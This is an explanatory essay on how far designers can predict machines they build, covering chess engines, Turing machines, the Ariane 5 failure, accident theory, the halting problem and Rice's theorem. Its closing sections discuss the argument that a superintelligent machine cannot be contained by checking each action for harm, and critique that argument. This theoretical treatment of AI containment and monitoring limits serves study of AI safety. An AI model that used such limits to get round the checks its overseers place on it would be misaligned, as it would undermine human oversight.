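# Can designers predict the behaviour of the complex machines they build?

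## What it means to predict a machine

To predict a machine is to say something true about its behaviour before it happens. The machine's designers, meaning whoever builds it and has full access to its plans, program or training procedure, are best placed to do this. But even designers get it wrong. Programmers find faults in their own programs years after writing them, and people who write chess programs lose to those programs. How far designers can foresee a machine's behaviour is a question in computer science and engineering. It also matters to courts and regulators, because liability for damage often depends on whether somebody could have foreseen it.

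The answer depends on what the designer wants to know in advance. The word "predict" covers at least four tasks:

- *Exact prediction* is saying precisely what a machine will output on a given input.
- *Property prediction* is saying whether a machine will ever, or always, behave in some stated way, without saying exactly what it will do.
- *Statistical prediction* is saying how often a behaviour will occur over a stated range of inputs.
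- *Outcome prediction* is saying what end result a machine will bring about, without saying by which steps.

The chess program Stockfish illustrates the differences. It is free, volunteers develop it in the open, and it plays far better than any human. A spectator at a match might wonder which move it will play next, whether it will ever play an illegal move, how often it wins, and who will win the match.

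### One chess program, four questions

Exact prediction means naming Stockfish's next move, which a person cannot realistically do by hand. Stockfish searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the best defence. A typical position offers 20 to 40 moves, so the program discards most branches early. According to the Stockfish FAQ, one version searching 50 half-moves deep followed an average of only about 1.5 moves per half-move. Millions of small comparisons determine which branches it keeps.

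A second computer can still predict the move by running the same version with the same settings on the same position. The developers routinely use this kind of exact prediction to check the program. A built-in benchmark searches a standard set of positions and counts how many positions the program examines in total. This count is called the version's signature in the Stockfish documentation. If someone compiles the program and gets a different count, their copy is faulty.

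Whether Stockfish will ever play an illegal move is a question about a property of the program. Correctly predicting its moves in any number of positions doesn't settle the question, because the next position might be an exception. The question also has to specify which inputs are allowed. For years the developers wrote the program assuming that every position it received was legal, and an illegal one could crash it. Since Stockfish 19, the program checks the position and shuts down with an error message if the check fails.

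Chess programmers look for this kind of fault with a test called perft. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* describes how the test counts all the sequences of legal moves down to a chosen depth and compares the total with a known correct one. It is a good test, but it can miss faults. In *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!*, Martin Bryant describes a bug he found in 2019 after rewriting his program, Colossus. The new version had passed its perft runs, and he would have bet a large sum that the code that lists legal moves was free of bugs. Then he gave it a position in which the forced win takes 89 moves, and Colossus reported a win in 8. The program had missed that a black pawn could block a check by moving to the last rank and promoting. The code worked with the colours reversed. Hundreds of billions of test positions had not exposed the fault. This bug left out legal moves rather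 than adding illegal ones, but in both cases the designer needs to know whether the list of moves is ever wrong.

How often Stockfish wins is much easier to find out. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a difference in Elo predicts a match score. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, the standard formula gives that player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. The developers report that Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on its predecessor, and a 44-point lead gives an expected score of about 56 in 100 games. This figure may not hold outside the test conditions, because it changes with the time limit, the opponents and the opening positions. At this level, the developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure a difference accurately.

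A known rate can also leave the outcome of a single case uncertain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers mostly from Valencia and Cambridge, describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all average 62.5% performance. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict quite well how the trip will go. For two of the six, road and weather give almost no guidance. A passenger would have good reason to prefer the cars with a visible pattern, even though the average is the same for all six.

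Predicting who will win tonight's game is outcome prediction, and a spectator can do it as well as the designer. If the opponent is human, Stockfish wins. Its developers say they can hardly rate it on the human scale any more, because a human would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. If the opponent is another top engine and the game starts from a balanced position, the safe forecast is a draw. Neither forecast requires any idea of the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes the same pattern for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

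### What the designer has in hand

A designer may start from a specification, a precise written statement of what the machine must and must not do. Even the rules of chess take work to state precisely. The handbook of FIDE, the international chess federation, sets them out in ordinary prose, which is enough for players and arbiters. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) replaces the prose with formal definitions. One is a function that takes two positions and returns "true" only if a legal move leads from one to the other. With such definitions, a mathematician can prove statements about the rules, for instance that after every legal move it is the opponent's turn.

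The program text expresses an algorithm, a finite list of unambiguous steps. To find the largest number in a list, for example, you remember the first number, then go through the rest in order, replacing the remembered number whenever you reach a larger one. Anyone who follows these steps gets the right answer without having to use judgement.

The standard mathematical model of a computer that carries out algorithms is the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a very small example. On a blank tape its table comes down to two rules:

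1. In state 1, write 0, move one square to the right and go to state 2.
2. In state 2, write 1, move one square to the right and go to state 1.

The machine writes 010101 and so on for ever. Its designer can answer every kind of question about it at a glance. The millionth symbol is a 1, two 1s are never adjacent, and half of the symbols are 0s. When a machine has a longer table of rules, the answers can be much harder to get, even though its designer still knows all the rules.

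A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine. It reads the other machine's table of rules from its own tape and carries them out step by step. Ordinary computers work similarly. A laptop runs the chess program Stockfish by reading its instructions from a file and carrying them out.

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often replacing negative sums with zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2×3 − 1×4 and passes on 2. Designers choose the arrangement of the units but not the weights. They write a training procedure, a program that adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones.

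Stockfish contains both kinds of material. People wrote the search, and a neural network scores the positions. Hand-written rules once contributed to the scores, but the developers removed the last of them in Stockfish 16.1. For version 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, which had been scored by another neural network from the Leela chess project. The weights file is a long table of numbers that nobody wrote, with no comments. Full access to a machine of this type means access to the training procedure and the table.

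General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots that answer questions on any subject, also lack a complete specification of correct behaviour because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, no single task defines what they are for. Stockfish's designers at least know what counts as a legal move and as a win.

### Before building, before use, during use

A designer may want a prediction at three different moments, and the evidence available at each is different.

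Before a machine is built, its designer can predict its behaviour only from the plan and from experience with earlier machines. Developers of the chess program Stockfish can guess that a change will help, but they don't rely on the guess. They make the change and play the new version against the old one. This is affordable for a chess program, but training a large language model (the kind of neural network inside a chatbot) costs so much that companies want to know how good the model will be before they pay for it.

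Once the machine is built but not yet in use, the designer can study it by reading the program, running tests, or trying to prove that the program meets its specification. The designer still does not know which inputs it will receive. Bryant was at this stage when he ran his perft tests.

The question is much narrower when a machine is in use, because its input is known and the designer no longer has to cover everything that might happen. The chess engine Stockfish gives a forecast of this kind for every position it examines. An evaluation of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent at a particular time limit, according to a model that the developers fitted to games Stockfish played against itself.

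A forecast made while an AI system is in use can come before or after the system computes its answer. A filter may block a request to a chatbot if a harmful reply seems likely, or it may check the reply before the user sees it. Checking a finished reply is easier, but by then the system has already done the computation, and the check may come too late if the output takes effect at once, as when a system steers a car.

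### Why a deterministic machine can be unpredictable to someone

A machine is deterministic if the same starting state and the same input always lead to the same behaviour. Turing machines are deterministic by definition, since the current state and the symbol under the head fix the next step. The designer of a deterministic machine may still be unable to predict what it will do, because predictability depends on the predictor's knowledge and resources as well as on the machine.

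Designers may be unable to predict a machine's behaviour because they don't know its exact starting state. AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the bumpers. The ball follows fixed laws throughout, but nobody can measure its starting position precisely enough to predict its path that far ahead.

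Computers can have hidden starting conditions too. In the forum thread *stockfish different evaluation values* (2018), a user had Stockfish analyse one position twice with two threads (parts of the search that run side by side). One run gave d1 to f3 as the best move, and the other gave c1 to d2. Other users explained that results with several threads are never exactly repeatable, because the threads share memory and divide the work differently from run to run. The processor's timing was in effect an unrecorded input. The variation disappears with one thread and a fixed search depth, which makes the benchmark signature possible.

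Designers may also know everything about a machine but lack the means to work out what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor can achieve within given limits on computing power, memory, time and data. For a deterministic system, a predictor free to use any computable function could reduce the error to zero, but finding that predictor may take far more resources than anyone has. So a machine's behaviour can be predictable with a supercomputer even if the person who programmed it can't predict it.

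True chance leaves a prediction error that no amount of resources can remove. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast gives heads a probability of 0.7. Its squared error is 0.3² when the coin lands heads and 0.7² when it lands tails, so the average is 0.7×0.09 + 0.3×0.49 = 0.21.

### Impossible in principle and too costly in practice

"Nobody can predict this machine" may mean that no method exists, or that a method exists but needs more computing resources than anyone has. The theory of computation deals mainly with the first, stronger claim. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and as much time as it needs, so if no Turing machine can answer a question, no real computer can either. Some questions about programs are undecidable in this way, which *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines as meaning that no algorithm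 finishes with the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

A question that a Turing machine can answer may still be beyond any computer that people could build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computations might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

Chess has a finite number of positions, so a designer could in principle check for illegal moves by having the program list its moves in every position, but this would take far too long. *Statistics on chess games* gives the number of legal sequences from the starting position as 20 after one half-move, 400 after two, 8,902 after three, and 3,195,901,860 after seven. By then each further half-move multiplies the total by about 27. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would finish the first seven half-moves in just over three seconds. If the growth continued at the same rate,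 twenty half-moves, or ten by each player, would take it hundreds of billions of years. Many sequences lead to the same position, and skipping the repeats would save a lot of work, but far too many positions would remain. To be certain that the program never makes an illegal move, a designer needs a method that doesn't check positions one by one.

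## Why writing the instructions is not the same as knowing the result

Someone who writes a program decides every rule the machine will follow, but may still not know what the result will be. The view that a program cannot surprise its author, or can do so only when the author has not been careful enough, is nearly as old as the idea of a general-purpose computer, and it is partly right.

### The claim that nothing comes out that nobody put in

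In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it. Ada Lovelace published notes on the design in 1843. In the last one, Note G, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

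People often repeat Lovelace's remark as "a machine can do *only* what we order it to do", but Alan Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the word "only" is not hers. She also did not think that users would know the engine's results beforehand. In Note F she wrote that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine can solve it, because knowing the series of operations is enough. Her example was the disturbances in the Moon's orbit, for which astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients. Fourteen of the published values differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. The owner of an engine that calculated the coefficients correctly would have learned something new, even though the engine had only followed orders.

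Arthur Samuel, who had written a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice, made a stronger version of the claim in 1960. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can escape the full control of their makers, and he cited IBM's checkers machines as evidence. Samuel replied in the journal *Science* a few months later. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

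This is a strong argument, and learning doesn't refute it. A checkers program that learns changes the numbers it uses to judge a position, but it does so by a rule that somebody wrote. Turing had made the same point about learning machines in general. The rules that describe how such a machine reacts to any possible history never change, and learning alters only lesser, temporary rules. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

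So Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from. That matters for deciding who is to blame, which seems to be what he cared about most. Two decades later Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears were largely unjustified, and complained that people who shared them were attacking the computer for human failings.

A programmer can write a machine's instructions without knowing what the machine will do. Similarly, the theorems of geometry all follow from a handful of axioms, but a pupil can learn the axioms in an afternoon without knowing the theorems. Even if everything the machine does follows from its instructions, concluding that the programmer knows what it will do requires assuming that the programmer sees everything that follows from them.

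### Turing's surprises

Turing disputed the premise that whoever writes a machine's instructions must know what it will do. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, explaining that he hadn't calculated enough or had calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then get a result he didn't expect. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of supposing that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

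A sceptic can answer that Turing was just being careless. On this view, a machine does something truly incalculable only if somebody has done the whole calculation correctly and the machine then does something else, without any breakdown or element of chance. No deterministic machine could pass this test, because a complete and correct calculation of what it will do gives, by definition, what it does. The test therefore rules out surprise for any such machine, but it leaves open how often designers can complete the calculation in practice.

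Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried. There are about 10^16 such numbers, so collecting every output at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years.

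Turing's challenge was for an outsider who sees the replies but not the program. Turing, or anyone else with a copy of the program, could have worked through its steps with pencil and paper and got the right answer. He wanted to show that a machine can follow fixed laws that nobody will discover by watching it. That limits users, inspectors and rivals, but it shows little about what designers can predict.

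Turing also proposed writing a simple program, like the mind of a child, and then teaching it, partly with signals for reward and punishment. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is also true of the people who make today's neural networks. But he added that the teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, as schoolteachers can often tell which pupil will finish an exercise first without knowing what is happening in the pupils' brains.

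Understanding a mechanism is therefore different from being able to predict what it will do. The person who wrote the Manchester program knew exactly how it worked but would still have had to do a long calculation to predict its next reply.

### Surprise and origination

Turing answered Lovelace's remark about originating things as if it were about surprise. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, while originating something has to do with what its maker was attempting and what other people later build on it. An artist can originate a new style and surprise nobody because nobody is paying attention, and a cook can surprise guests by following a recipe exactly.

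Some surprises, like Turing's with the voltages, occur only because people have limited memory and calculate slowly. Others make people revise how they understand a subject. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that the rules had always allowed but experts had not thought worth considering, and the experts changed their view of the game.

Lovelace's claim survives Turing's reply, since a machine that surprises its author every day may still originate nothing. But this distinction between surprise and originality doesn't help a designer who needs to know whether a machine will do damage, because a dull surprise is as much trouble as a profound one.

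### Wiener's argument from speed

Although Wiener quarrelled with Samuel, he conceded that perhaps, in principle, people can understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that a machine might finish its task long before anyone worked out how it had done so, when criticism would come too late to prevent the result. He compared this to a driver who sees an obstacle too late to brake.

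Wiener's evidence was checkers machines that, by his account, could clearly outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer chose the factors the machine could consider, such as the number of pieces lost or how freely the remaining pieces could move. The machine then worked out from past games how much weight to give each factor. The programmer could look up the weights at any time but could not have predicted them, and did not foresee many of the resulting tactics.

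Wiener and Samuel can both be right, because Samuel was talking about the source of the behaviour and Wiener about when people come to understand it. But Wiener's argument has a gap. Speed is a problem for a designer who has to follow the machine step by step, but much less so for one who has established beforehand that the machine will stay within some limit. A mechanical governor caps an engine's speed whether or not anyone can follow the pistons. Wiener's own advice is consistent with this. He wrote that if people can't intervene once a machine is running, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

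### Would an unpredictable machine still be a machine?

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that minds are not machines. Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile. Below a critical size, a neutron that enters the pile causes a disturbance that dies away, and above it the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that a machine could perhaps pass a similar threshold, so that one idea put into it would set off many more. Lucas was willing to grant that sufficient complexity might make such a difference. But he said that if a system could no longer be predicted from its parts and their starting state, it would have become a mind and stopped being a machine in the relevant sense, however its builders had put it together.

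This protects the claim that machines are predictable by changing what counts as a machine. It may be a reasonable move in an argument about minds, where Lucas needed "machine" to mean something definite. But if a control system of valves and relays does something its designers didn't foresee, they have the same problem whether or not they call it a machine. Lucas also treated unpredictability in principle and unpredictability in practice as the same thing. A system can follow its table of rules exactly, and so be a machine by anybody's definition, while its designers have no practical way to predict what it will do.

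### Counting the combinations

A machine doesn't need anything like a mind to be complex in this way. Take a control panel with 30 switches, each either on or off. Its designer may know exactly what every switch does, which is 30 facts. But the switches form 30×29/2 = 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so if switches can interfere with each other two at a time, there are 1,740 cases to consider. For example, turning on a heater and closing a vent might each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

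If any combination of settings of all 30 switches might matter, there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, cases to check. Checking one per second would take 34 years. A thirty-first switch adds only 30 new pairs but doubles the number of combinations. The number of possible states of a computer's memory grows in the same way. If each of the 1,000 units of storage in Turing's program held a single binary digit, they could be in 2^1000 different states, a number with 302 digits.

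These figures exaggerate the designer's difficulty, because most combinations are either unreachable or uninteresting. Bridge designers don't check every possible arrangement of cars, but they have a good reason to skip most of them, which the author of a program may lack.

### Why engineers can interpolate and programmers often can't

A few measurements of a beam cover an unlimited number of cases because its behaviour is continuous. A small change in the load makes a small change in the sag, as long as the beam stays within its working range. If the beam sags by 2 millimetres under one load and by 4 under twice that load, an engineer can be fairly confident about the loads in between.

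In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas argued that engineers cannot infer how software will behave between the inputs they have tested. He had just resigned from a panel advising the American government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and wanted to explain why he thought nobody could trust its software. A program moves between separate states, and changing a single digit in its input can send it down an entirely different path, so a program that works at 10 and at 20 may still fail at 15.

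Digital hardware has the same discontinuity, but much of it consists of one small circuit repeated many times. An engineer who has thoroughly checked one memory cell and its connections to its neighbours knows a great deal about a chip with millions of them. Software usually has far less repetition, because a programmer who needs the same thing done twice writes the code once and reuses it, which leaves a program made mostly of parts that differ.

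Parnas's contrast between physical structures and software is sound as a warning, but it does not hold in every case. A column under a growing load can hold steady and then suddenly buckle, and many programs, such as one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, respond smoothly to changes in input over most of their range. But software has no guarantee that the smoothness continues, and a test can easily miss the point where it ends.

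### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

The trouble began in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. Ariane 5 had two of these, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The engineers had carried over much of the design from Ariane 4, where it worked well. The failure then took the following course:

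1. The software included a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off. After lift-off its results had no use on Ariane 5, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. This was a leftover from earlier Ariane rockets, where it made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown.
2. The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 and built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value became much larger than it ever had before.
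3. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number. The largest number that fits in that format is 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion produced an error.
4. The specification called for the unit to report an error of this kind and shut its processor down. The reserve unit did so first. The active unit followed 72 milliseconds later, for the same reason.
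5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data, according to BTW Media's account of the sequence. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. About 39 seconds into the sequence, the rocket was meeting the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The forces tore the boosters from the main stage and triggered the self-destruct system.

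*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the report, states that the rocket behaved normally for the first 36 seconds. Step 3 is an example of what Parnas meant. The conversion works at 32,766 and 32,767 but fails completely at 32,768, and nobody could have predicted the failure from a trend in the earlier numbers.

The title of SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* is correct, but the overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The rocket was lost because the designers had also decided that the unit should shut down after such an error. That decision makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, since the reserve unit will almost certainly still work. If each unit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a random fault during a flight, both fail in only one flight in a million. But two copies of the same program given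 nearly the same input fail together, so the reserve adds no protection.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow in such conversions and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save processing time, because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin kept the values small enough, which was true on Ariane 4. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so checking the software against that specification would not have revealed the fault.

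Turing distinguished between errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine depart from its design, and errors of conclusion, where the machine works as designed but still gives a wrong result. Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers only errors of functioning. The Ariane 5 software ran as written, and the shutdown was in the specification.

The failure was unpredictable only in Turing's everyday sense. Investigators later ran a simulation with the actual flight path, and it reproduced the whole sequence. Someone could have run a similar simulation before the launch, but the project's full-system simulations had used a stand-in for the inertial reference units. The designers had the means to predict the failure but didn't know that this was the calculation they needed to do.

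### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this kind of foresight would always fall short for some machines. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he named two properties that make a system dangerous. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see or understand. *Tight coupling* means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

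At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators reasonably took this to mean that it was closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex interactions require operators on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately, and he argued that an organisation can't do both. Safety devices don't solve the problem either, because they are extra parts with interactions of their own.

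Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On the carriers, crews followed the chain of command in routine work, but when trouble came, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Perrow had ruled out this combination. Crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported small mistakes. The researchers' work became known as the high-reliability school.

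The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. The organisation that handled the weapons was wealthy and disciplined and had every reason to be careful, and Sagan had expected its record to support the optimists. But he found so many alarming incidents that he ended up closer to Perrow's view.

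Neither side can easily prove its case. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long safe period can't refute it. But a good record at a few carefully chosen organisations doesn't rule out a future accident either. The carriers' crews also repeated the same operations thousands of times and could learn from small errors. Designers often lack that advantage, as with Ariane 5, which failed on its first flight.

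Ariane 5 doesn't fit Perrow's account neatly either. Its parts were very tightly coupled, and the rocket broke up about three seconds after losing its reference units. But the failure followed in a few steps from one mistaken assumption, not from several independent faults coinciding, and a suitable simulation would have exposed the problem. So designers could have foreseen at least some accidents in complex machines.

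### Keeping the interactions weak

Perrow assumes that the parts of a complex system interact in many unplanned ways. Designers can try to prevent this. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why this often works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that many complex systems consist of subsystems that affect each other only weakly, even though the parts within each subsystem affect each other strongly. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*.

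Simon's example was a building divided by thick walls into rooms, with each room divided by thin partitions into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room even out quickly, while the rooms take much longer. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, you can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over a day, you need only the average temperature of each room. In general, each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through some overall quantity.

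Dividing a machine into modules reduces the number of possible interactions between its parts. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact. Suppose the designer groups the parts into ten modules of ten, and lets the modules affect each other only through a defined connection. Each module has 45 internal pairs, or 450 across all ten, and there are 45 pairs of modules. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. The designer can also study one module at a time.

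Programmers have relied on this idea for decades, and Parnas did much to establish it. In 1972, well before he criticised missile-defence software, he proposed that each module should hide one design decision from the rest of the program. Other programmers then need to know only what the module is meant to do, and its author can change how it works without making them change their own code.

A description of what a module is supposed to do can leave out a condition the module depends on. Ariane 5's inertial reference unit was a module with a well-defined connection to the rest of the rocket. On Ariane 4, it had reliably taken measurements and passed on data. But it also relied on the horizontal speed staying below a limit. The engineers could reason about the unit separately only because its specification for Ariane 5 left out the new flight path.

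## Why no general method can check every program

The right simulation could have predicted the loss of Ariane 5, but nobody knew which one to run. Designers can't avoid such guesswork by using a general checker that reads any program and reports whether it can ever do a particular bad thing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such checker is possible, even for the simple question of whether a program ever stops.

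### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it finishes after a finite number of steps. The halting problem is to find one method that, given any program and any input, correctly determines in finite time whether the program halts on that input.

You can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting for it to stop. But if it is still running after a million steps, it might stop at the next step or run for ever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

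A cleverer checker might study the program's text instead of waiting. Suppose somebody has written one, called `halts(p, x)`, which always finishes and always returns the right answer for program `p` on input `x`. A program's text is a string of characters, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. Anybody could then write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
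    else:
        stop
```

The checker fails when `contrary` runs on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns yes, `contrary` loops for ever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops, so either answer is wrong. Everything in `contrary` except the checker is easy to write, so the checker cannot exist.

This is called a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of an imagined table, which has a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. `contrary` differs from the first program in the first column, from the second in the second column, and so on down the diagonal. So it can't be any program in the table, although the table should contain every program.

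Turing's version asked whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that this is equivalent to asking whether a program halts. (In the title, Π₁ refers to claims about every case and Σ₁ to claims that at least one case exists.) They also prove that adding a statistical model to the checker doesn't remove the limit. In their set-up, the model proposes evidence, such as a number of steps after which the program stops, and a strict verifier tests each proposal. A better model finds more of the halting programs in a given time. But if the search gives up after a set number of attempts and returns "no", it is wrong about infinitely many programs.

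The diagonal argument produces, for each checker, a program that the checker fails on. No single program makes every checker fail, because for any program and input, one of two useless checkers is right: the one that always returns yes or the one that always returns no. The argument also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", because that answer about `contrary` isn't a mistake.

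### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same obstacle affects almost anything a designer might ask about a program's results. His theorem is about the function a program computes, which is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If at least one program computes a function with a given property and at least one computes a function without it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its function has that property.

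The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. "Returns 7 on input 5" qualifies, because any two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. "Has fewer than 100 lines" doesn't, and a checker can decide it by counting the lines. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this condition when they state the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. "Non-trivial" excludes only properties that every program has or that none has.

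The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard version in an appendix. Suppose somebody has a checker for "returns 7 on input 5", and you want to know whether some program `m` halts on an input `w`. You write:

```
test(y):
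    run m on w and ignore the result
    return 7
```

If `m` halts on `w`, `test` returns 7 for every input, including 5. If `m` runs for ever, `test` never reaches its second line and returns nothing. So you could give `test` to the checker, without running `test`, and learn from the answer whether `m` halts on `w`. No method can do this for every `m` and `w`, so the checker cannot exist.

For a different property, you replace "return 7" with the steps of a program that has the property. This works if a program that never answers lacks the property. If a program that never answers has the property, you instead use the steps of a program that lacks it and reverse the checker's answers.

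The theorem rules out many tools that programmers would like. One would check whether a login program accepts exactly one password. Another would check whether a rewritten program gives the same outputs as the original, which would have helped Martin Bryant when he rewrote his chess program Colossus.

For some of these questions, a general method can still confirm one of the two answers. If a program must never perform a forbidden action, someone who watches it for long enough will catch any violation, but no general method can identify every harmless program. Pérez-Acle shows that it is harder to check whether a program eventually answers every customer. An answer to one customer today doesn't guarantee an answer to the next, and a customer who is waiting today may still be answered tomorrow. So no general method can identify all the programs that meet this requirement, or all those that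 break it.

### A program that does harm only if another one halts

Alfonseca and colleagues applied these results to superintelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They asked whether people could contain such a machine by checking each action before it happens. They imagined a function `Harm(R, D)`, where `R` is the machine's program and `D` is its input, the state of the world. It returns "true" if running `R` on `D` would harm humans. A second function blocks the run in that case and allows it otherwise. For the sake of argument, they assumed a precise definition of harm.

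They then construct a program called `HaltHarm`, which takes a Turing machine `T` and an input `I`:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

`HarmHumans()` is a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. `T` has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so harm occurs exactly when `T` halts on `I`. A working `Harm` function would therefore solve the halting problem. This is the same construction as `test`, with harm to people in place of the number 7.

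The proof shows that no `Harm` function works for every program. But few people would call `HaltHarm` a superintelligence, so the paper needs its Assumption 2 to reach its conclusion. This assumption is that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program, and that its possible inputs include everything a universal machine could receive. The machine's programming language must also contain at least one operation that harms humans. From this the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

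### From every program to one machine

Assumption 2 matters to the argument. A universal Turing machine is a single machine, and its designer may know all its rules. But no method can decide for every input whether the machine will halt, because the input can contain any program. So designers who focus on one machine can still face the halting problem if that machine will run any program people give it.

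But a machine that can run any program won't necessarily do harm whenever a program halts. Suppose a designer connects a universal machine to nothing but a lamp, which lights up if the machine halts. No general method can predict for every input whether the lamp will light, but anybody can predict that the machine won't flood the building. Alfonseca and colleagues need a machine that would carry out the harmful operation after finishing any computation it was given, but they assume only that its language includes such an operation.

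*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes the same leap. It argues from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's on the limits of mathematical proof that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. What one machine does on one input cannot be undecidable, because one of the two worthless checkers gives the right answer. It can still be very hard to predict, but showing that requires examining the machine.

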